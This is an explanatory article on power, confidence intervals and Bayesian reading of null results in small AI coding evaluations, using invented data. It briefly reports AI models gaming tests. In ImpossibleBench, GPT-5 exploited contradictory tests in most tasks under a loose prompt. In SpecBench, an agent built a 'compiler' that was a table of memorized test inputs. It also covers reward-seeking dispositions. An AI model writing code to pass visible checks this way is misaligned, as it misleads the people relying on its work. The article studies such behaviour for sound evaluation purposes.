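# Null results in small-sample evaluations: the difference between finding no effect and showing that no effect exists

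## What a null result is, and the coding question used throughout

A null result is the outcome of a study in which a statistical test does not reject the hypothesis that the true difference between two conditions is zero. A drug trial gives a null result when about as many patients recover on the new treatment as on the old. An evaluation of an AI model gives one when a new prompt leaves the score roughly where it was. Reports of such studies often go from "we found no difference" to "there is no difference". The second claim is stronger because it also covers the patients or tasks that the experiment left out. A large and precise study can come close to supporting it, by showing that any true difference is probably small. A small study gives it much weaker support, because chance alone can move the result by as much as the differences that people care about.

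Evaluations of AI models are often small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a benchmark of around 300 problems in 23 categories, built with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. Some of the categories hold fewer than three problems. With only two problems, the difference between two models cannot reach the usual standard of statistical significance, even if one model solves both and the other solves neither.

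The example from here on is whether an AI model's disposition, such as a tendency to work for the grader rather than the user, affects whether its code generalizes. Code generalizes when it works on inputs and uses beyond the tests its writer could see.

### Dispositions, and how experimenters vary them

A disposition, which many researchers call a "propensity", is a stable tendency of a model to act in a certain way across situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from a capability, which is what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive assignment and still miss it because it is biased toward one gender or age group.

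The disposition in the coding question is close to what *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking: the model represents its grader, and its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This could harm code because tests cover a finite number of cases, and a model that aims at the tests can stop when those cases pass. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, warns that Claude sometimes concentrates on passing tests at the expense of more general solutions. But the disposition may have little effect, because on many tasks the easiest way to pass the visible tests is to write the correct algorithm. A model that aims to satisfy the grader would then produce much the same code as one that aims to serve the user. Only an experiment can settle whether the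 disposition harms code, and it has to change the disposition while leaving the rest of the model alone.

The easiest way to shift a model's propensities is to change its prompt. Romero and colleagues place each propensity on a scale from −3 to +3 and move a model along it with system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Wording can have a very large effect. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by exploiting the tests. GPT-5 did so in 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and in 1% under the strictest of four, although the four prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable benchmark. It is less clear that such a prompt changes a model's disposition. The strictest one told the model to stop and report flawed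 tests, and a model that follows this instruction may still have the same tendencies as before.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, changes the model's weights, so its effects persist without any instruction. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To check that the training had worked, they used synthetic documents to teach each version that two of these authorities preferred opposite coding styles. On short Python tasks, each version leaned toward the style of the authority it had learned to please. This is good evidence that the training changed the models' dispositions, but it is no evidence about generalization, since either style can produce working code.

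Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, without changing the prompt or the weights. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a 2026 post about the model Qwen3.6-27B, used 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. The experimenters recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and averaged the differences within pairs to get a steering vector. While the model wrote its answers, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations of one layer at every token (a word or piece of a word). A positive multiple pushed the model toward the automated grader, and a negative one pushed it toward the human. One reader of the post objected that the pairs also varied what the grader rewards, exact correctness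 in one case and overall quality in the other, and calculated that the vector was a roughly even mix of the two contrasts. So even when steering changes a model's behavior a lot, the experimenter may not know exactly which disposition has changed.

### How hidden tests score generalization

Evaluators withhold some tests to find out whether code generalizes. HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 Python problems, gives the model a function's signature and a description of what it should do, but not the test suite. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains, a solution counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. An extended version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 test cases to each problem because faulty code can pass a small test suite.

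Other designs give the model some tests to work with and score it on different ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build whole programs, such as a database. The visible tests checked the database's operations one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them in single queries, as a real user would. The specification already required everything the hidden tests checked, so an honest and competent implementation should pass both sets. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs, so it would pass tests that used those inputs and fail any others.

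*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a model may write code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones through an ordinary mistake, so this pattern alone is not evidence of gaming. Hidden tests measure whether the code generalizes. To connect the test results with a disposition, an experimenter has to compare arms (the conditions of an experiment) that differ in the disposition and in as little else as possible.

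### An invented dataset

The numbers in this example are invented, and later calculations reuse them. An experimenter prepares two versions of one model. The careful version is disposed to serve the user's purpose, and the test-focused version is disposed to satisfy whatever checks it can see. The experimenter randomly splits 40 coding tasks between the versions, 20 to each. An attempt passes if its code passes all the hidden tests for the task.

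| Arm (invented data) | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful version | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Test-focused version | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The effect size is the size of the difference between the arms, here 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points. It could also be measured as an odds ratio. The odds of passing are 15 to 5 in one arm and 12 to 8 in the other, so the odds ratio is 2. The calculations use percentage points because they are easier to think about.

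The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero, meaning that the two versions would pass the same share of an endless supply of such tasks. Even then, their counts on 20 tasks each would usually differ. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* treats each task as the toss of a weighted coin with probability *p* of a pass, so the number of passes in *N* tasks has variance *Np*(1 − *p*). If the null hypothesis is true, the best estimate of *p* comes from pooling both arms, which gives 27 passes in 40 attempts, or 67.5%. The variance for one arm is then 20 × 0.675 × 0.325, about 4.4. The difference between two independent arms has twice that variance, about 8.8, and so a standard deviation of about 3.0 passes. The gap of 3 passes in the invented experiment is therefore a typical result of chance.

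The p-value expresses this as a probability. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The z-test divides the gap by its standard deviation to give *z* = 1.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.31 on the bell curve. That probability includes gaps in both directions, since too much caution can also reduce the number of passes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of risk aversion, where reckless and paralyzed systems both do badly.

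Fisher's exact test does not use the bell curve. It holds the total of 27 passes fixed and counts the ways to divide them between two arms of 20. The most even split, 14 to 13, would occur half the time by chance. Every other split is at least as lopsided as the observed 15 to 12, so the p-value is 0.50. The z-test gives a lower p-value because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve, which causes a noticeable error with so few tasks.

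The significance level is the p-value below which a researcher will reject the null hypothesis. Researchers should fix it before they see the data, and by convention most choose 0.05. Both p-values in the invented experiment are far above 0.05, so it has a null result.

A test of this kind can make two types of error. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a significance level of 0.05 is meant to limit such errors to 5% of the cases in which there is no difference. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. The invented experiment rejected nothing, so it can only have made a type II error. The likelihood of that error depends on the design's statistical power, which is its probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size. A design with 20 tasks per arm has little power.

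### What the interval contains

Researchers can test values other than zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recommend varying the hypothesis and watching how the p-value changes. In the invented data, the observed difference is 15 points. True differences of zero and 30 points are equally far from it, so the simple normal formula gives both hypotheses the same p-value, about 0.3. If that p-value supports "disposition makes no difference", it equally supports "the careful version passes 30 points more". The data are most compatible with a true difference of 15 points, the value observed.

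A 95% confidence interval contains roughly all the differences that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Over many repeated studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference, if the assumptions hold. The textbook formula extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, which here gives −14 to +44 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that on small evaluations, including comparisons of two models, intervals of this type contain the true difference less often than stated. Newcombe's score method gives −13 to +40 points, which is the better interval to use here because the method performs better in small samples.

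The interval includes zero, but it also includes differences that would change anyone's decision. At +40 points, the test-focused version would fail four more tasks in every ten than the careful one, and no sensible team would deploy it for important work. At −13 points, it would be the better choice. A reader who learns only that the difference "was not significant" cannot tell that the experiment left all these possibilities open.

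More data would narrow the interval even if the model stayed the same. If the same pass rates had come from 200 tasks per arm (150 passes against 120, again invented), the z-test would give a p-value of about 0.001, though the difference would still be 15 points. A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a large effect can give an unimpressive p-value in a small sample, and that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis.

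### The classic statement of the error

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the trial has shown the treatments to be equal, when usually it has shown only "an absence of evidence of a difference".

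Their example was a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, which closes veins by injection, as treatments for variceal bleeding, a dangerous bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators' calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the difference they considered clinically worthwhile existed, the trial had a 5% chance of finding it significant. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The results of the invented coding experiment, with 40 attempts, are compatible with a difference twice as large.

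Altman and Bland advised readers who hear that there is "no evidence" of an effect to ask first whether there are any data, and if there are, to look for an estimate of the effect's size and not just a p-value. In their other example, researchers had run 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in patients who had had a heart attack. Only five had statistically significant results, but an analysis of all 24 together found that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Altman and Bland blamed the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors recognized the value of streptokinase.

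## How often a small evaluation misses a real difference

Nineteen of those 24 trials individually missed a benefit that the combined analysis found. Before running an evaluation, an experimenter can calculate how often its design will miss a real difference. That rate depends on the number of tasks, the noise in the scores, the significance level and the size of the true difference.

Nobody knows the true difference in advance, so the calculation starts from an assumed one. Suppose that the careful version would pass 75% of an endless supply of tasks and the test-focused version 60%. The invented experiment happened to observe these same rates, but now they serve as an assumption about the world: if the disposition costs 15 points, how often would 20 tasks per arm reveal it? (Putting observed rates into a power formula afterwards, to explain a null result, is a different and misleading practice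 that a later section takes up.)

### Power for two pass rates

A single attempt by the careful version passes with probability 0.75, so its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. For the test-focused version the variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides each variance by *n*, and the variance of a difference between two independent arms is the sum of their variances. This gives

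standard error of the difference = √(0.1875/*n* + 0.24/*n*) = √(0.4275/*n*).

With 20 tasks per arm, the standard error of the difference is 14.6 points. If the experimenter repeated the experiment many times with fresh tasks, the observed differences would roughly follow a bell curve centered on the true difference of 15 points, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

A test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 28.7 points. That threshold is 13.7 points, or 0.93 standard errors, above the center of the bell curve, and about 17.5% of the curve lies beyond it. Another 0.1% lies beyond the threshold on the other side, where the test-focused version would look significantly better. The power is therefore about 18%, so more than four in five such experiments would give a null result even though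 the disposition lowers performance by 15 points.

| Tasks per arm | Standard error (points) | Power if the true rates are 75% and 60% | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.6 | 18% | 40 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 37% | 26 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 63% | 18 |
| 150 | 5.3 | 80% | 15 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 90% | 13 |

*All rows use the invented pass rates. The last column keeps the careful version at 75%.*

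The 18% applies to the z-test, and Fisher's exact test is stricter with so few tasks. If the careful version passes 15 of 20, the test-focused version has to pass 7 or fewer for a p-value below 0.05. Fisher's test has a power of only about 11%, found by adding up the probabilities of every pair of counts that would give a p-value below 0.05.

More complicated designs may have no formula for power. For these, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The experimenter writes a short program that generates many fake datasets with the assumed difference built in and runs the planned test on each one. The power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. Because the assumed difference is a guess, they advise repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values.

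### The smallest difference a design can detect

The same calculation can start from a desired power and give the smallest difference detectable with that power. By convention, most researchers aim for 80%. For 80% of the bell curve to lie beyond the significance threshold, its center must lie 0.84 standard errors past that threshold, which is 1.96 standard errors from zero. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With 20 tasks per arm, that is about 40 points, so the design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a disposition that cut the pass rate from 75% to 35%.

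Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving the minimum detectable difference takes about four times as many tasks. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 tasks per arm. Showing that a difference is too small to matter can take even more, as a later section covers.

The minimum detectable difference gives readers a quick way to judge a null result. A team that cares about 10-point differences in code quality should conclude very little from a null result if the minimum detectable difference is 40 points. The minimum is not a sharp boundary, since the design with 20 tasks per arm will sometimes detect a 15-point difference and will miss a 40-point difference one time in five. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that studies reporting no change in a model's disposition should also say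 how large a change they could have missed.

### Significant results from small experiments are too large

Low power also exaggerates the differences that do reach significance. With 20 tasks per arm, an observed difference has to reach about 29 points to be significant. If the true difference is 15 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least about 1.9 times too large. The average significant result would be about 36 points, or 2.4 times the true difference.

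Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. At 80% power it is only 1.12. It becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and below about 10% a significant result also has a real chance of having the wrong sign. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. Other research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would average about eight times the true size.

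An exaggerated result can then lead to a misleading null result. Suppose a first team publishes a significant difference of 36 points, and a second team plans a replication with 80% power to detect a difference of that size. By the formula, the replication needs only 26 tasks per arm. If the true difference is 15 points, it has about 22% power and will probably find no significant difference, and readers may conclude that the disposition has no effect. This is why Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed effect on outside information, such as a review of the literature, and not on one earlier study or a small pilot.

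Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, doubt that the exaggeration ratio helps much with designing or interpreting studies. One alternative they prefer is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. For the invented experiment, this is the 29 points already calculated. Its advantage is that it can be computed without guessing the true difference. Both sides agree that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates.

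### Tasks and attempts

Language models usually give different answers when they repeat a task, and repeating a task takes much less work than creating a new one. An experimenter with 20 tasks might therefore run each one ten times and report 200 results per arm. Whether the repeats help depends on the source of the noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. A score then varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, which is the between-task variance, and a model may pass a given task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which is the within-task variance. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each,

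variance of the mean score = (between-task variance + within-task variance/*K*)/*n*.

More attempts per task shrink only the second term, which comes from the within-task variance. Suppose the between-task variance is 0.10 and the within-task variance is 0.11. Together they make 0.21, the variance of a single attempt when the pass rate is 70%. Twenty tasks with ten attempts each, or 200 attempts in all, give a variance of (0.10 + 0.011)/20 = 0.00555. With one attempt per task, it would take 0.21/0.00555, or about 38 tasks, to reach the same variance. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would only match 42 tasks attempted once each.

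Treating the 200 attempts as independent makes the standard error of each arm's pass rate look like 3.2 points when it is 7.4. If two arms had the same true pass rate and each attempted its own 20 tasks ten times, a test using the smaller figure would give a false positive nearly 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Averaging the attempts at each task first and treating the task averages as the data avoids this problem.

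Rerunning a benchmark and reporting the spread of the scores leaves out the between-task variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model gives the same answers every time, its score never changes and the spread across reruns is zero. But a different set of 100 questions could easily have moved either score by five. The spread across reruns is the right measure only if the experimenter cares about those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. The question about dispositions and code concerns tasks in general, so the choice of tasks has to count as a source of error.

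Miller advises against removing the within-task variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In one example, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, the model always answers correctly where its chance was above one half and always fails where it was below, so the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The experimenter would also be testing the model at a setting that users may not choose.

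Hidden tests do not increase the sample size, which is the number of tasks. HumanEval+ runs hundreds of test cases on each solution, but they all test the same code, so one bug can fail many of them at once. The extra tests make the pass/fail result for each task more reliable.

### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks can also resemble each other. A coding benchmark may take ten tasks from the same repository or generate several versions of a task from one template. A model that misunderstands the repository may then fail all ten. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

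clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs *i* ≠ *j* in the same group, of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *s*ᵢ is the score on task *i* and *s̄* is the mean score. The products are positive when two tasks both score above the mean or both below it, so tasks that tend to pass and fail together raise the variance. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

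The correction can be large. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which poses 250 math problems in each of ten languages, and 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

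Kaplan's tests of disposition use the same principle. Two of the test sets each have 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six paraphrases. Answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated, so Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit and resamples whole questions when estimating the error. The noise in these tests came mostly from the model's variability and less from the AI judge that graded the answers, so writing more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

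### Running both arms on the same tasks

The hypothetical experiment split its 40 tasks between the two versions, so one version may have received easier tasks by luck. If both versions attempt every task, each task's difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. This paired comparison reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two versions' scores. The benefit depends on whether the same tasks are hard for both versions, as is usually the case with two versions of one model.

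McNemar's test is the standard test for paired data when each version attempts each task once and is scored pass or fail. It ignores tasks that both versions pass or both fail, since these don't show which version is better. If *b* is the number of tasks that only the careful version passes and *c* the number that only the test-focused version passes, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). Under the null hypothesis, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either version.

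Power therefore depends strongly on how often the arms disagree. Suppose the true pass rates are still 75% and 60%. If the versions passed and failed independently, they would disagree on 45% of tasks, and the experiment would need about 150 shared tasks for 80% power. If they instead disagreed on 25%, with the careful version alone passing 20% of tasks and the test-focused version alone passing 5%, the variance of the difference on one task would be 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, about half the unpaired 0.4275. The experiment would then need only 80 tasks, or 160 attempts in total instead of 300. These disagreement rates are invented, but the reduction in sample size is realistic. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that on most evaluations the variance of a paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's accuracy, which is about half the variance an unpaired comparison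 would give.

Even with pairing, a very small experiment is likely to miss a real difference. With 20 shared tasks and a 25% disagreement rate, the versions would disagree on about five tasks. Even if all five favored the careful version, the exact p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the result would not be significant. With 40 shared tasks, they would disagree on about ten, and at least nine would have to favor the same version for the result to be significant. The chance that nine or more would favor the careful version is 38%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, uses this exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise.

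Repeated attempts become much more valuable after pairing, because pairing has already removed most of the between-task variance. Miller's sample-size formula covers both:

*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K* + *σ*²_B/*K*)/*δ*².

Here *ω*² is the variance across tasks in the true difference between arms, *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B are the within-task variances of the two arms, *δ* is the difference to detect, and 7.85 is 2.80 squared. The next table applies the formula to 20 tasks per arm, with the invented variances of 0.10 and 0.11 and an assumed correlation of 0.9 in task difficulty between the two versions.

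| Design (invented variances) | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, 1 attempt each | 14.5 | 41 |
| Different tasks, 10 attempts each | 10.5 | 30 |
| Same tasks, 1 attempt each | 11.0 | 31 |
| Same tasks, 10 attempts each | 4.6 | 13 |

Pairing the results by task or averaging over repeated attempts lowers the minimum detectable difference by about a quarter, and doing both lowers it by two-thirds. Wang found a similar pattern on HumanEval. For two typical models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison of single attempts needed an observed difference of 11 points for significance. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and both together reduced it to between 2 and 4. The gain can be larger still when the two models are closely related. When Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified,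 a set of 500 real software problems, the between-task part of the paired standard error was only about a sixth of the within-task part. This is encouraging for experiments on dispositions, which often compare two fine-tuned versions of one model.

This encouraging result depends on the disposition having a similar effect on every task. A tendency to work for the grader might ruin the code on the few tasks that offer a shortcut and have no effect on the rest. The true difference would then vary a lot from task to task, and extra attempts at each task would not reduce that variation. If the correlation in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the minimum detectable difference for the best design rises from 13 to 22 points.

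### Where the bell curve fails

Most of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends standard errors based on it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that they are acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. If a model passes 19 of 20 tasks, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 76% to 99%. If the model passes all 20, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the model never fails. (A separate section covers tests that find no failures.)

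The paper also covers less extreme scores, using 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed scores many times, also fell short. For a single pass rate, the Wilson method and a simple Bayesian method both came close to 95%. On small samples with grouped tasks or paired arms, only Bayesian methods designed for that structure did well.

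The simulations drew the true pass rates from the same distribution the Bayesian methods assumed, which favored those methods somewhat. In further simulations with other distributions, the advantage shrank, but the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. In the invented experiment, the simple Bayesian method gives almost the same interval as Newcombe's. So the formulas in this section are good enough for planning, where the assumed difference is the largest uncertainty, but the final analysis of 20 or 40 tasks should use an exact, score-based or Bayesian method.

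### Power in published research

Card and colleagues made the first large survey of power in language-model research in 2020, when the field still compared models on collections of short language tasks such as GLUE. They estimated the power of accuracy comparisons from 14 papers, and only 46% of the comparisons appeared to reach 80% power. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was smaller than the minimum detectable difference. On the smallest, WNLI, which had 147 examples, the average claimed gain was 1.7 points and the minimum detectable difference was 5.3. Studies with human raters were no better. The most common design had three people rate 100 items, and under typical assumptions it could reliably detect only differences of a fifth of the rating scale or more.

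Those tests are now obsolete, but many newer ones are smaller. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions. If two models each succeed on about half of the tasks, with one attempt per task, the minimum detectable difference is about 23 points on MLE-bench and 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing would reduce these to about 16 and 6 points. Even very large tests can miss small differences. Chandrahas reanalyzed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Those three were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons between the models, which makes significance harder to reach, and could not pair the answers because only the total scores were public.

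*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-training, gives a rare account of researchers acting on a power calculation. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to math problems, then counted the problems it learned to solve (gains) and those it could no longer solve (losses). They wanted to know whether losses made up a larger share of these changes under one training method than under another. One method kept solutions whose final answer was correct, and the other kept solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts.

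Their pilot used 112 problems and produced only 24 events per arm, because most problems were too easy or too hard for the model to change its result. Losses made up 42% of events under the first method and 54% under the second. They calculated that they would need about 249 events per arm to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. By the formula for two pass rates, the pilot's power was about 14%. They therefore built a set of 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time, which produced 255 and 233 events. The shares of losses were now 42% and 38%, a smaller gap in the opposite direction, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.41). Because the larger experiment had close to 80% power to detect a gap as big as the pilot's, its null result is fairly good evidence against a gap that large, but much weaker evidence against one of 4 or 5 points.

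Xu and colleagues also considered repeating the comparison on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. Their budget allowed 300 to 400 problems, which would have given 60 to 90 events per arm and roughly 28% to 39% power to detect the same difference. They decided not to run the second comparison because a null result would have been uninformative and a significant one unreliable. They advise researchers to state the power of every comparison that gives a null result.

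Their study also found that results varied between training runs, a source of error that testing on more problems could not reduce. They repeated the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Under the majority-vote method, three runs scored on the same 175 problems lost 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for each one gained. An interval based on the problems from a single run would have understated the uncertainty by a factor of about three. The same risk applies to an experiment that fine-tunes one careful version of a model and one test-focused version. However many tasks it uses, it has only one training run per version, so a difference between the two models could come from random variation in training as well as from the disposition.

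## How much a failure to detect should change belief

After a null result, a reader can use Bayes' theorem to work out how likely the effect is to be real. The calculation uses the experiment's power, but power alone is not enough. The theorem also settles most of the argument over the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Altman and Bland used as their title.

### Why a null result must count against the effect

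Let *H* be the hypothesis that the disposition lowers the pass rate, and let *E* be a significant result. Before the experiment, the probability of *H* is a weighted average of the two values it could have afterwards (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*).

The probability of *H* before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a significant result would raise the probability of *H*, a null result must lower it, provided both outcomes are possible.

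The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. The size comes from Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

odds of no effect after a null result = odds before × (1 − significance level)/(1 − power).

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For a null result, it is the chance of that result if there is no effect, divided by the chance of that result if there is an effect.

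Suppose a reader thinks that "no difference" and "a 15-point difference" are equally likely. With 20 tasks per arm and 18% power, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.82 = 1.16, so a null result raises the probability of no difference from 50% to about 54%. With 150 tasks per arm and 80% power, the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and the probability rises to about 83%. The smaller experiment changes belief little because a null result was likely either way. A significant result from it would have been less expected and would have changed belief more, raising the probability of a 15-point difference from 50% to about 78%.

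A reader's confidence after a null result should also depend on their confidence before it. Someone who was 90% sure of the 15-point difference should still be 89% sure after the null result from the small evaluation, and 65% sure after the one from the large evaluation.

### What the slogan gets right

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies the proof to an argument by Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States. In February 1942, Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that a secret organization was waiting to strike. Sabotage and its absence cannot both be evidence for the same plot. A secret organization might hold back, but a lack of sabotage is even more likely if no organization exists, so it should have lowered Warren's suspicion.

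One commenter on the post replied that Warren may have been considering three possibilities: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs and a disciplined group. The absence of sabotage does favor a disciplined group over scattered saboteurs, but it favors "no saboteurs" at least as much. The reply therefore justifies Warren's inference only if he had already ruled out "no saboteurs".

Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, also rejects the slogan, and uses unicorns as an example of absence being strong evidence. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, there is perhaps a 99% chance that someone would have found them. Finding none has a probability of 1% if unicorns exist and 100% if they do not, a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 against them. A more realistic case is an analysis in *The Economist* of whether social media has caused the rise in self-harm and suicide among teenage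 girls. Smartphones spread at different times in different countries, so any harm they did should have appeared at different times too. The magazine found no such link. Downey counts this as evidence against the hypothesis, though perhaps not strong evidence, since the test could have failed for other reasons.

Many people who repeat the slogan probably mean something weaker than its literal claim. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, suggests two possible meanings. One is the logical point that failing to prove a claim does not disprove it, which Yudkowsky also accepts. The other comes from significance testing, where researchers cannot judge the risk of a type II error from a null result without calculating the test's power. Both points are correct, and neither conflicts with the proof.

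The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts the proof that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but he argues that this evidence is often very weak. He therefore reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as an exaggeration. His main example is the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one supports common ancestry, but failing to find one counts only slightly against it, because few animals leave fossils and expeditions miss most of those. Similarly, an experiment with 18% power would miss a real effect of the assumed size 82% of the time, so a null result is only weak evidence against that effect.

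Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a claim that absence is not *objective* evidence. He doubts that statisticians would endorse a false slogan if they meant only that the evidence is weak. Everyone agrees that an expedition will find no intermediate fossil if the form never existed. But nobody can say with authority how likely the expedition was to miss the fossil if the form did exist, since that depends on guesses about habitat, burial and digging. Scientists may therefore agree that the failure counts against the form but disagree about how much. Strevens thinks agreement on the direction is worthless without agreement on the amount.

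The same difficulty affects the coding experiment, whose 18% power depends on an assumed difference of 15 points. But Strevens's contrast between finding and not finding is weaker here than it is for fossils. A form that never existed can't leave a fossil, so a single find proves that the form existed, whatever the chance of finding it was. A significance test gives false positives 5% of the time, so the weight of a significant result also depends on the power. The likelihood ratio is 3.6 at 18% power and 16 at 80%. If unknown power disqualifies null results as objective evidence, it casts doubt on significant ones too. Sober's reading is more useful for evaluations because it leads the reader to ask how weak the evidence is.

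### Using the whole result

Reporting only "not significant" leaves out most of the information in the counts. With 20 tasks per arm, that result covers everything from an exact tie to an observed gap of more than 25 percentage points.

In the invented dataset, the careful version passed 15 of 20 tasks and the test-focused version passed 12 of 20. If the true pass rates are 75% and 60%, the probability of exactly these counts is

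[C(20,15) × 0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵] × [C(20,12) × 0.60¹² × 0.40⁸] = 0.202 × 0.180 = 0.036,

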